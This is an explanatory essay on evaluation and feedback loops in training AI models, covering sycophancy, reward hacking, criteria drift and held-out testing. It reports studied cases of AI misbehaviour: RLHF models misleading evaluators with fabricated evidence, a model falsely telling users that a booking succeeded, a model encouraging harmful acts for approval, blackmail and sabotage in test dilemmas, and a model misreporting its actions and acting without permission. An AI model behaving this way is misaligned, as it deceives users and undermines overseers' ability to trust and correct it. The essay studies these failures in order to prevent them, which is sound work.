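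With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI found them concentrated in responses from an optional ChatGPT personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality's instructions explained only part of the rise in goblin mentions. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The reward applied only to responses generated with the Nerdy instructions, but as training made goblins more common in those responses, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in other responses.

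OpenAI describes the feedback loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The habit becomes more common in the outputs that the model produces during training.
4. Developers use some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with these words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy's retirement. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming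 tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures, using steering to patch a problem in the weights. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing the creature words.

The rise in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that reused outputs carried the habit from one model to the next, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those outputs, and other parts of training could have caused some of the rise.

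OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward signal but doesn't say whether that reward came from people's choices or from an automated evaluator following a description of the personality. The case therefore isn't evidence that human evaluators like goblins, or that their bias grew over several rounds. It does show that a small preference in a reward can outlast the feature it was meant for, once developers train on the outputs it favoured.

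The habit was also unusually easy to find, since anyone can count the word "goblin", but no standard test revealed it. Users complained, and one researcher happened to suggest the right words to search for. A growing tendency to agree with users or leave out objections would be harder to find, because no single word marks it.

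## When the model changes the judgement of its evaluators

The calculations for trait A assumed that people pick it 55% of the time in both the first round and the fiftieth. But by the fiftieth round they have seen many of the generator's outputs, which may have changed how they judge.

Suppose evaluators approve 60% of a summariser's outputs in January and 75% in June. The summaries may have improved. But the evaluators may also have worked out what they want from a summary after reading so many. They may have got used to the summariser's style and come to like it. Or the summariser may have become better at making its mistakes look right. A developer can't tell from the approval rate alone which of these happened, and it matters because the next generator will train on the June judgements.

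### Finding out what one wants

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) studied nine software practitioners as they decided how to test a language model's output. The model had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria and graded outputs as good or bad, and a program used the grades to select automated tests.

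Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Another participant did not wonder whether the model should be allowed to take "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike until seeing outputs that did so, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading outputs.

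Judgements that change in this way should count, and the later ones should count for more, because the evaluator knows more by then. Evaluators' ability to revise their judgement is a good reason to keep them in the loop, since a checklist written in advance covers only the mistakes its writer foresaw, and every retrained generator can make new ones. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a list of criteria that grew during training as new weaknesses appeared. Some of the added criteria required evidence, and others penalised answers that listed too many things.

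Criteria drift also makes older grades less reliable. One of the nine practitioners twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't believe it was bad. A reward model would have learned from those grades as if they were sincere. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. Most rating tools for training data could allow this too.

Some of the revisions are harder to interpret. Two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. They may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage, in which case they might have kept the rule with a better model. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would never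 fully settle, even with more time, because they depend on which outputs people see. The study can't show whether that is true, because it had only nine developers, who each had at most 40 minutes.

### Tastes that follow the outputs

Wei and colleagues model a loop in which a generator's outputs shape users' tastes, those tastes shape which outputs users pick, and the picks shape the next generator. Each output x has a list of feature scores, such as how much a picture looks like an airplane or a cat. The users' taste w is a list of weights on the same features, and the reward r(x) is the sum of the scores weighted by w. When users see several candidates, they pick each with a probability proportional to exp(τ × r(x)), so a larger τ makes them more likely to pick the candidate with the highest reward.

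Two equations then describe a round. The first gives the next generator:

p_new(x) = ρ × p_ref(x) + (1 − ρ) × p(x) × H(x)

Here p is the current generator, p_ref is the reference data and ρ is its share of the training data. H(x) is how many times more common x is among the picks than among the generator's outputs. With very many candidates, it equals exp(τ × r(x)) divided by the average of that quantity over all outputs. The second equation moves the users' taste towards what the new generator produces:

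w_new = (1 − δ) × w + δ × (average feature scores of the new outputs)

The number δ sets how fast tastes change. If it is zero, this is the curated loop with fixed preferences.

A small δ can reverse the outcome. Suppose again that trait A starts in 20% of outputs, users prefer it 55% of the time, and there are very many candidates to choose from. Having the trait and lacking it are treated as two separate features, with τ = 1 and δ = 0.1.

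| Rounds | Share of A, fixed tastes | Share of A, changing tastes | Users who would pick A over an output without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| 4 | 36% | 27% | 49% |
| 10 | 65% | 14% | 43% |
| 15 | 83% | 2% | 37% |

When tastes change, users' liking for trait A fades before the trait becomes common, because most of what they see lacks it. If tastes changed a tenth as fast, trait A would still win. So the result depends on how fast the generator changes relative to its users' tastes, and an early lead for either one can decide it.

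Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any single kind of output can displace all others if it starts with a large enough lead in both the generator and the users' taste. Enough reference data prevents this, because the loop reaches the same stable end point wherever it starts.

They tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a program in place of users. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 images and trained on 5,000. Without reference data, a simulated taste for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to more than 95%, and a simulated taste for cats had the same effect on cats. When 90% of the training data was reference data, all ten classes stayed about equally common with either starting taste. The team also ran the loop on text, using the language model GPT-2 and news articles on four topics, and reports that those results fit the theory too.

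These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes, because the simulated users began with a pure preference for one class and changed by only 1% per round. Fixed tastes would have led to much the same result. The proof also requires far more reference data than the experiments used. With τ at 5, as in the image experiments, the proof guarantees a single outcome only if users' picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues note that their limits describe the worst case, and a single outcome did appear when picks made up 10%.

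Designing the reference data seems more immediately useful. The team wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each keep at least 8% of the output. An equal mix of classes failed at 50% of the training data but succeeded at 80%. A mix designed for this goal succeeded at 33% and cost two-thirds as much as the 80% mix, although each figure comes from a single run.

If people's tastes do move in this way, the new tastes are still theirs, and it makes sense to give them what they now like. But their approval is weak evidence that the generator has improved, because they would have come to like a different generator's outputs too.

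### Judgement after contact with a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) gives better evidence that AI outputs change people's judgements, from experiments with 1,401 people. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers output "more sad" 65% of the time.

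The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label.

Fifty new people then did the task alongside the biased classifier. They gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad", and they weren't copying, because they gave these answers before seeing the classifier's. People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no significant change. The bias also grew less when the researchers told participants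 that the classifier was a person.

The experiment covers one pass through the loop, from people to a classifier and back to other people. The researchers didn't train a second classifier on the new answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing. They also don't know how long the bias lasts.

A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants looked at sets of three such images for 1.5 seconds each. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the images and in 38% afterwards. Among people who looked at abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28% to 27%.

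Contact with AI can also improve people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about two points. Relative to the starting point, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one influenced them more.

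### Approval without correctness

Evaluators can also keep the same standard but become worse at applying it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. The study used two models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare the real quality of the models' work with people's approval of it.

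For the reading questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar arguments and tried another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they first watched how people check code. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, 35 experienced readers and ten programming students judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

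| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | Judgements that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41% before, 65% after | 43% before, 59% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 47% before, 70% after | 41% before, 48% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 30% before, 48% after | 31% before, 46% after |

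Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. With the first reward, people did worse than chance at choosing between two answers. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed 27% of the full tests and the earlier model's program passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

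Readers had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need 15 minutes to read. The effect would probably shrink if readers had more time, although many paid raters are also in a hurry. Wen and colleagues also tested rewarding models for actual correctness. These models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding human approval rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

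Judgements like these shouldn't count, even by the evaluators' own standards, because the evaluators wanted the right answer and would have withdrawn their approval if they had known that the answer they approved was wrong. In a closed loop, however, their mistaken approvals become training data for the next reward model.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model over repeated rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist, and users told it that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use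 drugs. The model learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so.

The model did this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement. The other 98% got ordinary advice, and their feedback didn't correct the behaviour because the model could distinguish the two groups by how users described themselves and learned a separate response to each. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because their prompts don't resemble what those few users wrote.

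Neither remedy the team tried was reliable. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

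All of these users were programs, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem could arise even if only a small minority of real users acted this way, which seems right. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, since a model usually knows nothing about the rater. Meta's training on heart emojis from real users had milder side effects, but it lasted only one round, whereas Williams and colleagues ran many.

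### How people rate answers that affirm them

More recent work has tested the assumption that users reward answers that are bad for them on real people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026, *Science*) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

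The Decoder quotes the example of someone who left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the missing bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. Those who got affirmation rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two, people imagined being in a conflict, and the effects were larger. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced them just as much.

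Participants nevertheless rated the affirming answers 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many called it objective or fair.

A loop that learns from such ratings would therefore train the next model to affirm people more. The affirmation might also change later ratings, because a user who leaves a conversation more certain of being right may give a lower rating to the next answer that disagrees. The study didn't test this.

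Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more affirming. Their experiments show that the incentive exists, but not that it caused the behaviour of the 11 models they studied. Newer models have since replaced some of them, including GPT-4o. The chatbots also either affirmed or disapproved, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism.

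### Telling learning from being led

One could object that all teaching changes taste. A piano teacher changes what a pupil enjoys hearing, but we don't usually discount the pupil's opinion of a performance for that reason. If developers threw out every judgement that exposure to the model's outputs had changed, they would lose their most experienced evaluators, including everyone who had discovered a new criterion while grading.

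The objection is right that change alone is no reason for suspicion. In the experiment with moving dots, the accurate algorithm changed people's judgements as much as the biased one did. But that doesn't mean developers can trust every change, and asking evaluators isn't enough to tell which changes to trust. People in that experiment underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, and many people thought a chatbot was objective when it had simply affirmed them.

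Developers first need to know whether judgements have changed. For automated evaluators, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests rescoring a fixed set of answers during training and calculating one minus the correlation between the new and original scores. The same method could work with people. But if evaluators start giving every answer one point more, the correlation is still perfect and the measure stays at zero, so developers should also compare the average scores.

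Where there is a right answer, developers can check whether the changed judgements are more accurate. If evaluators may have missed something, developers can give them the missing facts and ask again. An evaluator who has learned to prefer short summaries will still prefer them, but one who approved a program because it passed two tests will change their mind after seeing it fail the rest. For advice, it would help to ask users again a month later, when they know how it turned out.

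Matters of taste are harder, but random assignment would help. Half of a group of new evaluators could spend a month with one summariser and half with another that has a different style, and then all of them could judge the same mixed set of summaries. If both halves have moved towards the same standard, they have probably learned something about summaries. If each half now prefers the style it has been reading, exposure to that style has changed its preferences.

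This comparison would miss a fault that both generators share. All 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' study affirmed users more than people did, so evaluators could spend a month with any two of them and come to agree that good advice takes the user's side. The test would therefore need a third group that spends the month reading advice from people.

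## Keeping an independent test when evaluations are used for training

Suppose a company trains a chatbot for tax questions on its users' ratings, and the share of answers that users approve rises from 70% to 80%. The rise could come from better answers, but it could also come from a more confident tone or more good news about refunds.

A simple formula shows what a second test can add. Write the gain in a score as

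ΔS = Δq + Δb,

where Δq is the change in true quality and Δb is the change that comes from the biases of the people or program giving the score. Training raises the sum through whichever part moves more easily. A second source with different biases would report a gain of ΔS′ = Δq + Δb′. Subtracting one from the other gives

ΔS − ΔS′ = Δb − Δb′.

True quality contributes equally to both scores, so the difference between them reveals only biases that the two sources don't share. If a second group of users likes good news about refunds just as much as the first, both scores will rise by ten points, and the company may attribute the whole gain to better quality.

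A held-out evaluation is a test whose results developers never use for training. It isn't necessarily independent. If a company sets aside a random tenth of its users' ratings, that tenth is held out, but it has the same biases as the rest because it comes from the same people answering the same question.

### Degrees of independence

A test can differ from the training judgements in its prompts, its evaluators, the question they answer and its method. The company could vary each of these for the tax chatbot.

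| What changes | Example | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | The same users rate answers to new questions | Answers that fit only the questions used in training | Those users' tastes |
| Evaluators | Other users rate the answers | Tastes peculiar to the first group | Biases that most users share |
| Question | Accountants say whether each answer is correct | Answers that people like but that are wrong | Mistakes that accountants overlook |
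| Method | A program calculates the tax and compares the result | Mistakes that people overlook | Anything the program doesn't calculate, such as clarity |

Suppose the ten-point gain shrinks to nine points on new questions and eight with new users, while the share of answers that accountants call correct rises by only one point. Most of the gain then came from something other than correctness. The answers may still have improved by becoming easier to understand, so the company should also test whether readers can act on them.

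The most informative way to change the test is often to ask a different question from the one used in training. Wen and colleagues could show that RLHF had raised approval without raising correctness only because they already knew the right answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, then gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

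OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

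The company did not publish how it weighted the reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the ratings. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer's total is 0.14 lower (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If they make up half, its total is 0.10 higher, and training will make flattery more common.

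Before the launch, OpenAI's results on fixed datasets, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some in-house experts who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were partly about tone and style, and none of the experts explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it.

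OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against the experts' unease, and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

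The explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the new reward, so the ratings may have mattered less than the other changes. Its account of the testing is stronger evidence, because it knows what its testers reported and had little reason to invent a warning it had overruled.

#### Why the A/B test missed the problem

An A/B test is a good way to find out whether an update makes users approve more, because users are assigned to versions at random. It doesn't show whether they are right to approve. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of frank answers and 66% of flattering ones. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to 60% and changes nothing else, approval rises from 61.2% to 63.6%. With 100,000 rated answers for each version, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.2 points,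 so the update looks like a clear success.

OpenAI's A/B test used new prompts and probably many new users, but it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answer. The company also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage, which can favour flattery too. The in-house experts instead judged whether the model followed OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

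The problem became clear within days of the launch, even though the test users had seemed happy. One possible reason is that an A/B test averages ratings. If 2% of users find a model disturbing and the rest like it slightly more, the average can still go up. After a launch, those 2% are a large number of people who can describe what is wrong and compare examples. OpenAI doesn't specify which signals were decisive.

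### A leaderboard as an outside test

Developers can select and train their models to suit Chatbot Arena, although it seems to offer a more independent test because its visitors keep writing new prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on records of two million votes and counts 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

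To see how much luck matters, the team entered the same image-reading model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap. If these are 95% margins, a developer who publishes only the better of two identical entries will gain about six points on average.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the published model. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects that the larger gains in the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The paper reports those gains inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for only 10 in another.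 LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Fresh votes remove luck, as the operators say, but they come from similar visitors answering the same question, so they won't correct for a model that has learned those visitors' tastes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that votes on the site favoured agreeable answers to mistaken claims about morals or relationships, and fresh votes would probably favour them too.

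*The Leaderboard Illusion* also measures what a developer can gain by training on the site's data. It reports fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures and testing each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
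| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena points out that an automated evaluator grades ArenaHard, so the experiment did not measure visitors' votes. This is a fair objection, although ArenaHard rankings correlate closely with rankings from those votes. It is also unclear how much of the gain is a problem. A model that gets better at the questions people ask has improved for those people, and a multiple-choice test might not measure that improvement. But the win rate on the site's prompts more than doubled while the MMLU score stayed about the same or fell, so a developer can't use that win rate to measure general ability.

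### Training on cases that resemble the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem at Anthropic using automated evaluators. Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data.

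| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with better ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The last two look equally good on this test. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of these audits, although it was trained on far less data.

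Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect but does little to reduce it elsewhere. If the model misbehaves in 22% of test runs, a developer who runs the test 20 times has a 99% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If training lowers the rate to 1%, that chance falls to 18%, even if the model behaves as badly as before in other situations.

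A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate on the test fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

### Image generators that score themselves

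People can also provide the outside test for a loop that otherwise runs without them. Some image generators can also interpret pictures, so developers can have the model score its own pictures by how strongly it favours answering "yes" when asked whether a picture matches its prompt. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained a generator called Scale-RAE on such scores for 2,000 steps. The scoring weights stayed fixed in one version, but in the other they changed as the generator trained, because generation and scoring shared them.

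In both versions, the model's scores for its own pictures rose while the average score from three outside models, including PickScore, fell. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures show what their prompts describe, the generator lost 7.6 points with fixed scoring weights and 9.4 with shared ones. Sharing the weights also made the scoring less accurate. On a fixed set of good and bad pictures, the chance that the model scored a good one higher than a bad one fell from 81% to 63%.

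Three raters then compared pairs of pictures for 100 prompts, one made before training and one after, without knowing which was which. Both pictures in a pair started from the same random noise. The table leaves out undecided answers.

| Scoring weights during training | Raters found the original picture truer to the prompt | Raters found the original picture better rendered |
| --- | --- | --- |
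| Fixed | 67.9% | 54.0% |
| Shared | 74.1% | 57.1% |

The differences in rendering are within the margin of error. The trained generator's pictures looked fine but often showed the wrong action, pose or arrangement of objects. An evaluation based only on which picture looked better would probably have missed the damage.

The researchers also let the outside models score some of the pictures during training. Without these scores, a version that fixed the scoring weights early in training ended at 44.9 on GenEval, compared with 49.5 for the original generator. The result was 54.4 when the outside models scored one picture in 16, but 51.5 when they scored every picture and the self-scores no longer counted, even though the outside models' own scores rose much more in that case. The outside scores were useful for detecting problems when they were kept out of training, but became a poor measure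 of quality once they were the whole reward.

The GenEval results are more trustworthy because Chen and Pan kept the test out of training. They compared its prompts with their training captions and removed 186 near-copies, and they did not use its scores to choose settings or versions.

### A workflow for testing a closed loop

A developer can combine precautions from these cases into a single workflow. Each step catches a different failure.

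| Step | Failure it catches | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate pools of evaluators and prompts | Answers that fit particular raters or questions | Fewer judgements for training |
| Frozen comparison model | Small gains that don't add up, and shifts in evaluators' standards | Keeping and running an old model |
| Audit of what the reward favours | Rewards for length, flattery and other irrelevant traits | Writing test pairs for each trait |
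| Tests for traits nobody rewarded | Side effects of training | A list of tests that is never complete |
| Stated stopping rule | Overoptimisation | Ending some useful runs too early |
| Release gate | Launching despite a known problem | Delays and false alarms |
| Rollback | Problems that appear only after release | Keeping the old version ready for use |

The developer should assign evaluators and prompts to a training pool or a test pool before the first round. The test prompts must also stay out of any reference data. Two halves of the same workforce will share most of their biases, so the test pool should include people from outside that workforce and some who have never seen the generator's outputs.

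Every later version can be compared against the same frozen model. Suppose ten successive versions each beat the previous one in 51% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the tenth should beat the original 60% of the time. If it wins only half, the small gains did not accumulate, perhaps because evaluators' standards had moved with the generator. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes only 400 comparisons, while distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 10,000. Evaluators can also re-rate the frozen model's old answers to check whether their standards have drifted.

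The developer can audit the reward by scoring pairs of answers that differ in only one trait, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The developer should repeat the audit after training, when the pressure from the reward may have shifted to another trait. If training penalized agreement, the audit should use a different detector from the penalty, because the generator may have learned to flatter in ways the penalty's detector misses.

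Tests for unrewarded traits are the hardest to plan, because developers have to guess what might go wrong. Listing the words, formats and kinds of answer that have become much more common than in the frozen model's outputs can make this easier. Such a list would probably have revealed ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" without anyone suggesting the word. A few experienced people should also talk to the model without a script, since at OpenAI only such testers noticed anything wrong with GPT-4o before its launch.

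It is best to write the stopping rule before training, when nobody has a promising new model to defend. For example, the developer could stop training when the reward model's score has risen at two checks in a row but the test pool's preference for the new generator over the frozen one has not. With 400 comparisons per check, a real gain of one percentage point would look like a loss about 39% of the time, so a rule that reacted to a single check would stop many useful runs.

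Companies can stop expensive training when they have a strong enough reason. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training for its Astra models for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and held back some larger runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It did this to secure its training systems, which is an easier reason to justify than a levelling off in evaluators' preferences.

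A release gate needs someone with the authority to block a launch, preferably from outside the team that trained the model. Its rules should specify in advance which results block a launch and how to weigh testers' doubts. Otherwise a team can always find a favourable number to counter a vague objection.

Rollback limits the harm from problems that get through, but it doesn't undo what has already happened. The flattering GPT-4o was available for several days, and the ratings and conversations from those days came from a model that OpenAI later withdrew. A developer in that position should exclude this data from later training, or at least label it, so that the problem doesn't return.

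### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor on two aspects of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

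OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had earlier described the model as state-of-the-art in several fields, including software engineering and science.

In both cases, OpenAI had a model that looked better on most measures, but it also had evidence of a problem with the model's behaviour. In 2025 the evidence was a few testers' impressions, and OpenAI launched the model. In 2026 the evidence came from tests designed to find such problems, with the previous model as a comparison, and OpenAI held the new model back. By then it had also introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use.

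This suggests that the promises of 2025 had some effect, although a model that misreports its actions or exceeds its instructions is a more obvious danger than one that is too agreeable. Neither report links the faults to human feedback or gives the test scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. A model that users love and that fails only a sycophancy test would be a harder test of the release gate.

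### The cost of unused judgements

A company that has paid for 10,000 expert judgements would probably lose little by keeping 2,000 of them out of training for use as a test, though it may be reluctant to do so because expert time is scarce. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, quality grew so slowly with the number of comparisons that training on 8,000 instead of 10,000 would reduce the gain by only about 1.2%. The 2,000 test judgements would measure a win rate with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

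The objection is stronger for small projects. Wu and colleagues trained their best interface generator on only 181 sketches. Holding out a fifth of those would leave 36 judgements for testing, with a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the test could detect only large failures. It may be better to train on judgements from ordinary users and save the experts for testing, especially if the experts can answer a question that users can't. The generator then learns less from the experts, but the developer is more likely to find out whether it has learned the wrong thing from the users.

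Another objection is that a held-out test loses its independence even if nobody trains on it. Developers look at the result, change something and test again, so information about the test gradually gets into the generator. Suppose a team makes ten versions that are all exactly as good as the frozen model and compares each with it 400 times. The highest-scoring version will win about 54% of its comparisons on average, through luck alone. With 50 versions, it will win nearly 56%.

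As LMArena argues, fresh judgements of the chosen version correct for this luck, but they don't correct for what developers learn about the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that a company can benefit from Chatbot Arena's prompts without training on them, for instance by using them to decide how much of each kind of training data to include. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests face the same risk. Once a low score can block a launch, teams have a reason to adjust the model until it passes, which may not make it less sycophantic in conversations the tests don't cover.

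Developers can slow this down by limiting how often they run the final test and reporting only whether a version passed. Ten pass-or-fail results contain at most ten bits of information, while one percentage reported to a single decimal place can contain almost as much. However, a team that learns only that its model failed will have more trouble fixing it.

Eventually the test needs new material. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how human a chatbot sounds. It starts with 50 cases rated by people, which language models use to write scoring rules and more cases. People add new ratings when the test no longer covers what matters. This saves human effort, but a developer still has to check that the generated cases haven't copied a bias from the original ratings.

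After the company retires a test, it can train on the judgements from that test, so holding them back only delays their use. The replacement judgements should come from people whose ratings have not yet been used to train the generator, and at least some of those people should answer a different question from the one used to produce the reward.
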